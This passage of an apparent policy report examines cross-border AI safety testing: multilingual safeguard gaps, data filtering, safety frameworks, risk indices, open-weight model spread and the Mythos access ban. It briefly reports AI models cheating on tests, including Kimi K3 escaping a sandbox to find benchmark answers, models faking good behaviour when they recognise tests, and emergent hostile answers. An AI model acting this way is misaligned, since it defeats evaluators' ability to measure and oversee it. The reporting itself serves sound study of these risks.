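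The gap depends on more than how much text exists in a language. Models resisted tricks especially poorly in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, and in Kiswahili resistance fell to about 50% for at least one model. In Farsi, which has less training data, the two models gave 496 answers to 248 questions. Of these, 21 were unsafe only in Farsi, and six were also unsafe in English. Other researchers have found that models produce more harmful content in languages with little training data, and Adan and colleagues point out that standard safety tests rarely check for this.

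It is unknown whether the gap is closing. The multilingual test used two open-weight models from 2024, and as of October 2026 the Network had published no joint test since the one on agents. Today's models understand most languages far better than those two. That should help them recognise a harmful request in Telugu, but it also makes them more useful to someone who gets past their safeguards.

Official support for a language may help. The smaller model in the agent test officially supported English, French and Hindi, but not Farsi.

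| Language | Larger model's pass rate | Smaller model's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57% to 60% | 24% |
| French | 51% | 35% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% |

The smaller model did worst in Farsi, and at least as well in the other two supported languages as in English. Only the French lead is large enough to take seriously. Better tool use could explain these results as easily as better safety training.

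Vij and colleagues recommend that developers train and test models on material written in each language they support, instead of relying on translations. This is sensible because translated prompts often contain foreign names and odd phrasing, but the joint tests didn't measure whether this approach works.

A separate filter is another option. Canada's institute found that a small filter model flagged 100% of the Farsi fraud prompts as harmful and 96.5% of those about sensitive information. But many of the sensitive-information prompts were harmless, so such a filter would also block a lot of legitimate work.

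### What the Network's guidance settles

The Network, or NAAIMES for short, completed its first guidance for testers in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) is meant for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, mostly of what a model can do. It settles several of the problems that came up in the joint tests:

- Testers should grade every model by the same criteria, but may adapt prompts and settings to bring out each model's full ability.
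- They should adjust those settings on one set of questions and report results from another, so that they don't tune the test to its own answers.
- They should run each question several times and report the margin of error.
- They should check a model judge against human grades on a representative sample.
- They should keep full logs, record who hosted the model, and investigate any large difference from other published scores.

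The last of these would have caught the misleading first score in Japan's test of GLM-5.3. The rule about judges is too weak because it doesn't mention languages. A tester could check a judge on a mostly English sample and still claim to have followed the rule. According to the AI Security Institute, members had already agreed in February that tests should consider different languages and cultures, so requiring human grades in each language would be a natural addition.

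The guidance excludes tests of safeguards and most of the problems specific to testing agents, which were the subjects of the Network's two largest joint tests. It also excludes tests of how a model tends to behave and studies of how much a model helps people do something harmful. It doesn't cover how to interpret results either, so two institutes could follow it perfectly, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

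It also leaves open whether a cheaper test that uses less computing power is good enough, and what a tester with little money should do first. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's institute suggests starting from the decision the test will inform and running a light test before a thorough one. Members plan to work on agents next.

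### Accepting another institute's result

To use a British result without repeating the whole test, Kenya's institute would need to know exactly which model version the British tested, who hosted it, and what prompts, tools and token budget they used. It would also need the logs, the number of attempts and the margin of error. For any result that depends on a model judge, it would need human grades in the languages Kenyans use.

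Some details of safety tests are dangerous to share. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold details such as questions about weapons or successful ways around safeguards. An institute could let a few trusted colleagues from abroad inspect the withheld material. Otherwise, foreign institutes would be relying on its reputation more than its evidence.

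It should also rerun part of the test. The best example of two institutes reaching similar results separately is the Japanese and American testing of GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code. The comparison worked because software checked whether the code ran, so neither language nor a judge's opinion affected the results. Repeating a test can also be useful, since other people's results helped expose the error in Japan's first score.

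A country with few testers could therefore accept foreign results on abilities like hacking, after a small rerun, and focus mostly on testing safeguards in its own languages. Even that requires access to the models and the means to run them, which not everyone got in the joint tests. Adan and colleagues found that the leaders always ran the main tests. Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing for the agent test, but Singapore ran them, and there is no record of Kenya running a model in any of the three exercises. There is no such record for Canada either, so national wealth doesn't fully explain the pattern.

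India is in a weaker position because it is outside the Network. Canada's institute graded the Telugu answers in the multilingual test, relying on one native speaker, and Singapore's institute graded the Hindi answers in the agent test. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a joint test. This would take some of the leading institutes' time, but it would let people who speak a language check the judge that grades answers in it.

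## Do safety methods and company practices spread between countries?

Safety findings, methods and company practices can spread between countries, as can test results. Researchers may describe a behaviour that models elsewhere also show (a finding), or invent a technique that works on other people's models (a method). A company may also copy something a foreign competitor does, such as publishing its tests for dangerous abilities (a practice). Findings and methods spread fairly easily because researchers share papers, tests and open-weight models. Practices spread less easily because they burden companies and few governments require them.

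### The same behaviour in Chinese and American models

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, drew scrutiny in August 2026 because it had escaped a test sandbox to find a benchmark's answers online, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The two companies work under different regulators and presumably wanted no such behaviour, but their models cheated in much the same way.

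A developer should therefore treat a finding from another country as a reason to check its own models, but shouldn't assume the behaviour will be equally common in them, because rates depend on the model, its tools and the task.

Tests have spread too. WMDP is an American multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Researchers at Anthropic and the UK AISI have used it in experiments, and Concordia uses it in Beijing to monitor models from around the world. Concordia is borrowing a Western tool, as Shanghai AI Lab does with Inspect, while Western researchers borrow mainly models from China.

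### Why Western researchers experiment on Qwen

Many safety experiments require a model's weights, because researchers can't study a model's internals through a chat window and closed developers allow only limited retraining, if any. Alibaba's Qwen models are a popular choice because they are free, capable and available in many sizes. Some of the best-known Western safety papers use Qwen or DeepSeek models, though the overall share that do is unclear.

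In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The models then gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave people. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's closed GPT-4o and in a Qwen coding model. Because it appeared in both, researchers can look for the cause in Qwen with some confidence that it matters for closed models too.

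Researchers who test only Qwen learn what can happen in a language model, but not how often it happens in a closed one. Leading closed models are probably much larger, and in Fudan's study of test recognition, larger models faked good behaviour more often. A kind of deception that is rare in a small Qwen model may therefore be common in a large closed one. Closed products also have filters and monitoring that a downloaded model lacks, so an attack that works on Qwen may fail on them.

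Studying one family of models so much is also risky. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues rewarded a Qwen maths model at random instead of for correct answers, and its score on a maths test still rose by about 21 points. The same method often failed on Llama and on OLMo, an American open model. The study tested ability rather than safety, but a safety result could depend on a quirk of Qwen in the same way. Two papers that confirm a result on unrelated models may therefore be stronger evidence than ten that confirm it on Qwen.

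### Teaching a model less

Data filtering is one method that has gone from research into products in several countries. A developer removes text about a dangerous subject before training, so that the model never learns about it. Developers add most other safeguards later, by training the finished model to refuse harmful requests. Anyone with the weights can undo those safeguards with further training, often within a few hundred steps.

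The most thorough public test of filtering is by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers, from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AISI, filtered text about biology that could help someone make a weapon:

1. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology.
2. Software searched the training data for those terms. More than 90% of documents contained too few of them to need another look.
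3. In the strictest version, the researchers removed all the remaining documents. In a milder one, a small classifier reread some of them and rescued the harmless ones.

The team then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filtered text. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed. The filtered models knew much less about the risky biology and did as well as the unfiltered ones on other subjects. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, more than ten times as many as models with the best safeguards added after training.

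O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps isn't much for someone who already has the equipment. They expect good training text on weapons to be harder to get than computing power. They found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone gave it the relevant documents.

Other tests of filtering training data have had varied results. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025) used it to cut a model's score on weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's lead over guessing. Rathi and Radford (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026) removed medical text a few characters at a time instead of by the document. Filtering worked better on larger models. Their largest model, still tiny compared with a frontier model,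 was about as bad at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

Some developers were already using the method. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from the training data of its 2025 open-weight model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) explains that filtering is also the usual safeguard for models trained on biological data. The genetic model Evo 2, for example, was not trained on the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants.

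### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot used data filtering to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing its weights. It removed cybersecurity material from the training data and security tasks from the later stage in which the model learns by trial and error, but kept the general coding tasks. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had seen the model's hacking ability rise steadily with further training, although no one had intended to train that ability.

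Moonshot measured the effect using its own benchmark, which consists of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It succeeds if at least one of three attempts lets it run arbitrary code.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
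| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |

Kimi's hacking ability more than doubled between K3 and K3.1 Pro. The 90.5% and 81.0% are scores for K3.1 Pro without and with the cuts, so they don't show a decline over time. Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57.2 points. The cuts prevented 9.5 points of that rise, or about a sixth.

It is unclear whether Moonshot's engineers drew on the Western research, but they had other good reasons to filter training data. Filtering suits open-weight models because every copy lacks the removed knowledge until someone trains it back in. Chinese developers also had practice, since the national standard GB/T 45654 calls for filtering illegal content from training data. Political pressure may have contributed. The White House had accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips. A week before the launch, China proposed banning exports of AI technology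 for generating malware, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The proposal probably came too late to prompt the filtering, but the concern behind it was older.

The most likely reason for the small effect is that hacking is largely a coding skill. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts found in few documents. A model can't easily work out an obscure laboratory procedure for itself, but one that understands code well can find mistakes in it. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also describes how the coding ability that customers pay for can help attackers.

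Moonshot also seems to have started filtering late. K3.1 Pro was made by training K3 further, and K3 had already learned whatever its original training data contained about security, whereas the biology researchers filtered from the beginning. The benchmark may also understate the effect of filtering, because it gives the model the source code and a hint, and filtered models can use information they are given.

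Moonshot said it wanted only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. By its own figures, the cuts also put K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's open model, which it would otherwise have beaten. But a criminal can download the DeepSeek model instead. Because the limit depends on what closed models can do, it will also rise as they improve. Moonshot replies that open models help defenders too, for instance by checking old software that nobody has reviewed for years.

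The benchmark doesn't measure how much extra training would restore the missing skill. Researchers have measured this for protein models of several sizes, and anyone with enough computing power could do the same for K3.1 Pro.

Filtering can also spread as a tool for censorship. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment research, points out that a simple keyword filter can remove a historical event from a model's knowledge and a more advanced one can remove a viewpoint. Better filters for biology could therefore also help a government remove a massacre from a model's knowledge.

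### Who kept the Seoul promise?

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published one, according to METR.

| Country | Published a framework | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
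| China | – | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | Cohere | – |
| France | – | Mistral |

(Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company.)

Nine of the eleven American companies that signed in Seoul kept their promise to publish safety frameworks, compared with three of the nine other signers. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging two of the signers, Zhipu and Mistral, to publish theirs. It made the same recommendation to Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had not signed.

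The institute's reviewers think that the Chinese companies leave extreme risks to the government, which the reviewers call "complete passivity". This fits the view that these companies treat safety as a matter of compliance, since China's filing process doesn't require a framework. Mistral, by contrast, has to write a framework under the EU's Code of Practice but doesn't have to publish all of it. Samsung and IBM may think their models are too far from the frontier for a framework to matter.

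Laws may spread this practice more effectively than promises. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks, and a company that doesn't follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

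A published framework may still commit a company to very little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%, so good practices haven't spread far even among the companies that publish frameworks.

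Weak practices can spread as well. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies judge their risks relative to their competitors', much as Moonshot does with hacking, and warned that this could lower everyone's standards. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases citing what competitors do.

### Concordia's risk monitor

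Frameworks describe what companies intend to do. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests how their models behave by running models from different countries on the same public benchmarks. The platform combines each model's capability score and safety score into a risk index. A model that can give detailed information about pathogens and rarely refuses to do so would have a high risk index for biology.

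The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers.

| Risk area | Rise in the highest risk index over a year | Related result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 31% | The best score on a set of hacking challenges rose from 25 to 40 |
| Biological | 38% | Four models beat human experts at troubleshooting laboratory procedures |
| Chemical | 17% | Only 30% of models refused more than 80% of harmful questions |
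| Loss of control | 50% | Only four models scored above 80 out of 100 for honesty |

Reasoning models were much more capable than others but about equally safe, contrary to the 45-degree principle. Companies in the same country differed widely. In the US, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models had low risk indices in every area, while xAI's Grok became sharply riskier on loss of control. In China, the risk indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose and then fell in the cyber, biological and chemical areas, but Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biology.

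The report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was not. In August, Concordia AI reported a severalfold rise, but a change of method may explain part of it, because Concordia had launched a second version of the platform in July.

A company can't improve its score on the monitor by publishing more, which is a strength. But a low index may only mean that a model isn't very capable. The monitor also overstates the safety of open-weight models. In 2025 it found them about as safe as closed ones, but that finding applies to the models as released, before anyone has removed their refusals through further training.

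### What the AI Safety Index rewards

The Future of Life Institute grades companies as well as models. For the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. One was Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and the other six work in North America or Britain. The table shows three of the six areas they graded.

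| Company | Score (out of 4.3) | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Zhipu | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | D- |
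| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

The American lead in safety rests mainly on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In Concordia's 2025 results, only the Claude and GPT models consistently resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI also account for nearly half of the American lead in the index, where the five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. Without those two, the American average drops to 1.33, and most of the remaining lead is due to Google DeepMind. Meta and xAI together average 0.99, and xAI scores lower than both Zhipu and Alibaba, so an American company outside the leading three isn't necessarily safer than a Chinese one.

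The size of the lead also depends on how much credit a company should get for disclosure. In the section on current harms, which includes several benchmarks that test the models directly, the American companies average about 1.5 on the index's grade scale and the Chinese companies about 1.4. In risk assessment, where reviewers need to see what tests a company has run, the American companies average about 1.8 and the Chinese companies zero. The comparison isn't perfect, because the current harms grade also covers privacy and military work, which may have lowered some American grades.

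The index also gives companies credit for answering its survey. The five that answered, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Zhipu, are also the top five overall, although Zhipu beat Alibaba by only 0.01. The survey may not have caused this ranking, because companies with good practices have more reason to answer. Still, a developer that tested its models thoroughly without disclosing it would score badly, and that could apply to the developers of some of the Chinese models for which SemiAnalysis found no published safety results.

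The index rewards disclosure, which is reasonable because outsiders can't rely on tests they can't see. But this makes it a better guide to which companies outsiders can hold to account than to which models are dangerous. In the clearest case, the reviewers found that Alibaba's models did better than expected on the benchmarks, but gave the company a failing grade on risk assessment.

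## What happens when a model tested in one country is used in others?

The AI Safety Index grades Alibaba as a company, but Alibaba has little control over how people abroad use its Qwen models. A hospital in Nairobi could use Qwen through Alibaba's online service, download the weights and run them on its own computers, or choose a derivative model that another organisation made by training Qwen further. If the model had a dangerous fault, the hospital's choice would determine who could fix it.

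### Service, download or derivative

| | Developer's service | Downloaded weights | Derivative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can test it | Any customer, but early or deeper access needs the developer's consent | Anyone with the hardware, including the model's internals | Anyone, if its maker publishes the weights |
| Who can correct it | The developer, for all users at once | Each organisation that runs it | Its maker, for users who install the new version |
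| Who can withdraw it | The developer, or a government with power over the developer | Nobody | Its maker can stop offering it but can't delete copies |
| Who can be held responsible | The developer, if the user's country has power over it | In practice, usually whoever runs it | Unclear, as several organisations shaped it |

Testing a model through its developer's service also tests the service's filters and monitoring, which don't come with the model's weights. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) therefore tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 both on Moonshot's own service with its filter on and on another company's computers without that filter. Testing both is a good idea, but the second setup also had reasoning switched off, so either change could explain a difference in the results.

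One advantage of downloaded weights for testers is that they don't change. A copy on a hospital's computer will still have the faults it had when it was tested. The developer of an online service can change the model overnight, and last month's test then describes a version no longer in use.

Responsibility is harder to settle. The EU can fine a foreign developer that sells a model in its market, and China can shut down a public chatbot at home, but neither power helps much when someone runs downloaded weights in a third country. Derivative models make it even harder to decide who is responsible. Suppose India's agriculture ministry built its farming adviser on a foreign open-weight model, and a contractor trained it on data about local crops. If the adviser recommended the wrong dose of fertiliser, the contractor could blame the original model, the original developer could reply that it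 never offered a farming adviser, and the ministry might be unable to tell who was right.

### Kimi K3, from service to download

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Until it published them, Moonshot could still change the model for everyone or withhold the weights. On 23 July, the UK AISI and the US centre published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) records that Moonshot uploaded the full weights on 27 July.

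The American average on ExploitBench comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The other results come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026).

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code it liked | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
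| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Network attacks completed | – | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The network attack is on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It is easier than a real attack because nobody defends the network, setting off an alarm has no consequences, and the designers deliberately left a way through. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

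K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers switched off safeguards that the public versions of the American models have, so the table compares what the models can do rather than what a criminal could easily get from them. An ordinary customer would have met resistance from the American models but little from K3, so the practical gap was probably smaller than the one between 32% and 76%.

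The scores are rough for several reasons. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests the two institutes could run, and they estimated K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%.

The testers may also have missed some of K3's ability. The joint assessment doesn't estimate how much, but AISI acknowledged in its study of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro that its setup probably underestimated open models slightly, because it had not tuned the tests to them. Japan's first score for GLM-5.3 shows that the error can be much larger. K3 also ran arbitrary code in a third of the tasks in Moonshot's own benchmark. That benchmark had different targets and rules, so the two results don't contradict each other. But K3's zero out of 41 shows only that it failed against one difficult target, not that it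 couldn't write a serious exploit.

The finding that open models were well behind also soon became outdated. The US centre scored GLM-5.3, which came out in August, at 61% of the maximum. That is nearly double K3's score, although it counts the best of three attempts at each task.

Moonshot used the same two stages for K3.1 Pro in October, launching the service first and promising the weights by 4 November. Maier pointed out that nobody outside the company could check Moonshot's figures until the weights were out. For K3, at least, two governments published their own figures first.

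### Can other governments trust American findings?

CAISI, the US centre, has published assessments of Chinese models since 2025. That year it found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In November it assessed Kimi K2 Thinking, a predecessor of K3, and called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. K2 Thinking solved 40% of the hacking puzzles in Cybench, compared with 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5, but it beat all the American models in the comparison on one of two maths tests.

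The centre also found that K2 Thinking agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's positions about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English, and very little in Spanish or Arabic. A government that tested the model only in English would have missed most of the effect, although the score depends on which positions the testers chose to count.

A foreign government has reason to be suspicious of these reports. The US centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which also controls the export of American technology, and most of its findings favour American companies. Some findings also depend heavily on which models and tasks are compared. The 2025 report rated DeepSeek worse on cost, but when AISI compared advertised prices in 2026, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per hacking task and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. The two comparisons used different models and tasks, so both findings could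 be right, but someone who read only the American report might have concluded that DeepSeek's models were poor value.

The two governments' estimates of how far DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed were closer. CAISI put the model about eight months behind the frontier across a range of abilities. The British testers found that it matched a closed model five months older on short hacking tasks, but did worse than a closed model seven months older in the simulated network attack.

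Other governments can trust some of these results without trusting the American government. Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench and made it public, and software grades the answers. Japan's score for GLM-5.2 was 21% of the maximum, close to the 24% in the joint assessment. The British institute's name on the K3 report also helps, but a rerun by a country with no stake in the rivalry would help more. The censorship scores need more independent checking because they involve political judgement.

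Even readers who trust the numbers can draw different lessons from them. Shen's article on K3 led with how far the model was behind American ones. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, quoted the finding about K3's safeguards and concluded that Chinese models already pose real risks of misuse. Both readings are fair, but a ministry that saw only Shen's would have worried too little about misuse.

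### How far Chinese models have spread

The most detailed adoption figures are from 2025. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, used data from Hugging Face, where developers share models:

- Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads and American developers for 15.8%.
- In September 2025, Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models.
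- In the same month, 63% of new derivative models had a Chinese model as their base.

By March 2026, Qwen alone had more than 100,000 derivatives on the site, according to Cheung and Wang.

Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users. A student might download a model and never open it, while a company might download it once and serve a million people. Meinhardt and colleagues acknowledge that no single source of data covers all the places where open models run. Adoption also varies widely between models. A month after its release, K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

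The share of derivatives is better evidence of influence, because each one took someone work to make. Governments have backed some of this work. Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Qwen, and K2 Think, from MBZUAI and G42 in Abu Dhabi, is also built on Qwen. Neither government could have got a model of that quality so cheaply by starting from scratch. But both models inherited whatever Alibaba's engineers had trained into Qwen, including any faults that Alibaba never published tests for.

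### Do safeguards survive further training?

Further training can often easily remove an open-weight model's refusals, but according to AISI, the British testers usually didn't need it. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a hacking task, asking a few more times was enough to get it to comply. Filtering the training data has a longer-lasting effect, as O'Brien and colleagues found for biology, but it only slightly reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability.

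A company that adapts Qwen for customer service could unintentionally weaken its safeguards by changing how it behaves on subjects the company never thought to check. Betley and colleagues saw this kind of change when they trained models on insecure code. A test of the original model is therefore useful background, but it can't replace a new test of the adapted model.

Nobody could run a full set of tests on every derivative. At the price of Japan's GLM-5.3 test, running one test on each of 100,000 Qwen derivatives would cost about $68 million, most of the UK AISI's annual budget. The actual cost would be lower, since most derivatives are much smaller than GLM-5.3. Many also have hardly any users, so a sensible institute would start with the derivatives used by its country's hospitals, banks and ministries. For most of these, it could first test refusals and behaviour in local languages,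 and keep the expensive tests of dangerous abilities for derivatives whose makers had added such abilities. Singapore is well placed to do this, since its researchers have already built a test of harmful language in four local languages.

### Who gets the head start?

Open-weight models have consistently trailed the best closed ones at hacking. The UK AISI estimated the gap by testing both kinds of model on 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that need an expert, and on a simulated network attack. It paired each open model with the closed model that had the most similar results and counted the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on the short tasks and one from November 2025 in the network attack, a gap of four to seven months. Open models released between January and September 2025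 had trailed by six to ten months.

The British institute calls this gap "preparation time". If in April a closed model becomes good at finding software flaws, defenders can use it to fix flaws in their own software before an open model with the same ability appears, perhaps between August and November. After that, anyone can use the ability without safeguards or monitoring.

But only someone with access to the closed model can prepare in this way. A bank outside the programme would have no head start, or a shorter one if it got access later. If it got access at the start of July, it would have one to four months left instead of four to seven. It would also need the right version, because the safeguards in public versions may block defensive work along with attacks.

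Outsiders still benefit indirectly when a software company fixes a flaw in a widely used browser or operating system, because everyone who installs the update is safer. Those fixes don't protect software that only one country uses, such as a national payment system, unless someone with access examines that software too.

The estimate may not hold for the latest models. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, and warned that it could not predict from its results how soon open models would match them. So far, open models seem to be catching up quickly. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulated network attack, in three of ten attempts, and Kimi K3 finished it in one of ten about three months later. Anthropic claimed in September that GLM-5.3 had hacking abilities in the same class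 as Mythos. That would mean a gap of roughly four months, though Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in making Zhipu's free model sound dangerous.

### Foreign access to Claude Mythos

Anthropic thought Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, so it chose who could use it. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, the first users in April were 12 American technology companies and 40 other organisations that Anthropic did not name. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that by June there were about 200, including the US government.

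Among foreign governments, Britain was by far the best placed to assess Mythos Preview. Its institute tested the model and published its findings in April. Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about the model, and only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. The German agency had learned something about how Mythos worked but could not test it. The EU's legal powers were little help, because Anthropic had not put the model on the European market. The Decoder attributes Britain's advantage mostly to the expertise of its institute, which had skilled testers and an established relationship with developers.

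In early June, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos after weeks of talks, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 to the public. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

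The US ordered Anthropic to block foreign access to its top models, and that evening the company switched both off for everyone. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not practically separate users by nationality on a shared online service. By several accounts, the order was the first export control aimed at particular AI models. Some early testers kept Mythos Preview, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access.

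The US government apparently acted because it had heard of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the method narrow and argued that other public models could find the same software flaws without a bypass. It also pointed out that the US government and the UK AISI had helped test the safeguards before launch. The UK AISI's work therefore couldn't keep the model available, even to people in the UK.

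The US government allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Users in other countries might reasonably ask how that alignment affects them.

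Access for testers remained uncertain. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK AISI, although comparable American organisations did get it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that ENISA began testing Mythos 5 at about the same time, so the EU was examining a model that Anthropic had already replaced.

These events worried governments and companies well beyond Europe. In Canada, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026) described shockwaves through the technology industry. Japan is looking for partners so that it can depend less on the leading American and Chinese companies. It held its first high-level AI talks with France in June and agreed in July to regular talks with India, according to *Japan courts India, Malaysia to escape US-China AI duopoly* (South China Morning Post, 2026).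 This effort began before the ban, since the framework for the Indian talks dates from April, but the ban showed the Japanese government that the danger of depending on foreign companies was real.

Talks with India and France won't give Japan a replacement for Mythos soon. Japan's memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI don't obviously help either, because a company can't provide access that its own government forbids.

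### The case for open weights, and against

The shutdown in June is a good argument for open weights. A government that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever happens in Washington or Beijing, and can run it without sending private data abroad. Its researchers can also study the model's internals and test it without permission. Japan's institute was able to find the mistake in its GLM-5.3 test partly because it was free to run the model again with different settings.

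The argument against is that everyone else gets the same independence. When Anthropic got its order, it could withdraw Fable 5 within hours. If testers found that Kimi K3 was much more dangerous than they had thought, Moonshot could correct its own service and publish a better version, but it couldn't delete existing copies or see who was misusing them.

If a model gives biased answers about caste, local testers can measure the problem and train the model further to reduce it, and open weights make both easier. Local testing can also reveal that a model could help someone attack a hospital or make a pathogen, but it can't stop a criminal in another country from using a copy. The benefits of open weights probably outweigh the risks for most open models today, but that gets harder to defend as models get better at hacking.

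A developer could keep many of the benefits by waiting longer between launching the service and publishing the weights. The eleven days for K3 were enough for limited tests in one area. A few months would let several institutes test the model properly and give defenders some time to prepare in every country where the service was available. The developer would lose some attention and goodwill, and competitors might not wait. Testers would also need some access to the weights during that period, because testing the service alone can't show how easily someone could remove the safeguards.

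### China's debate about limits

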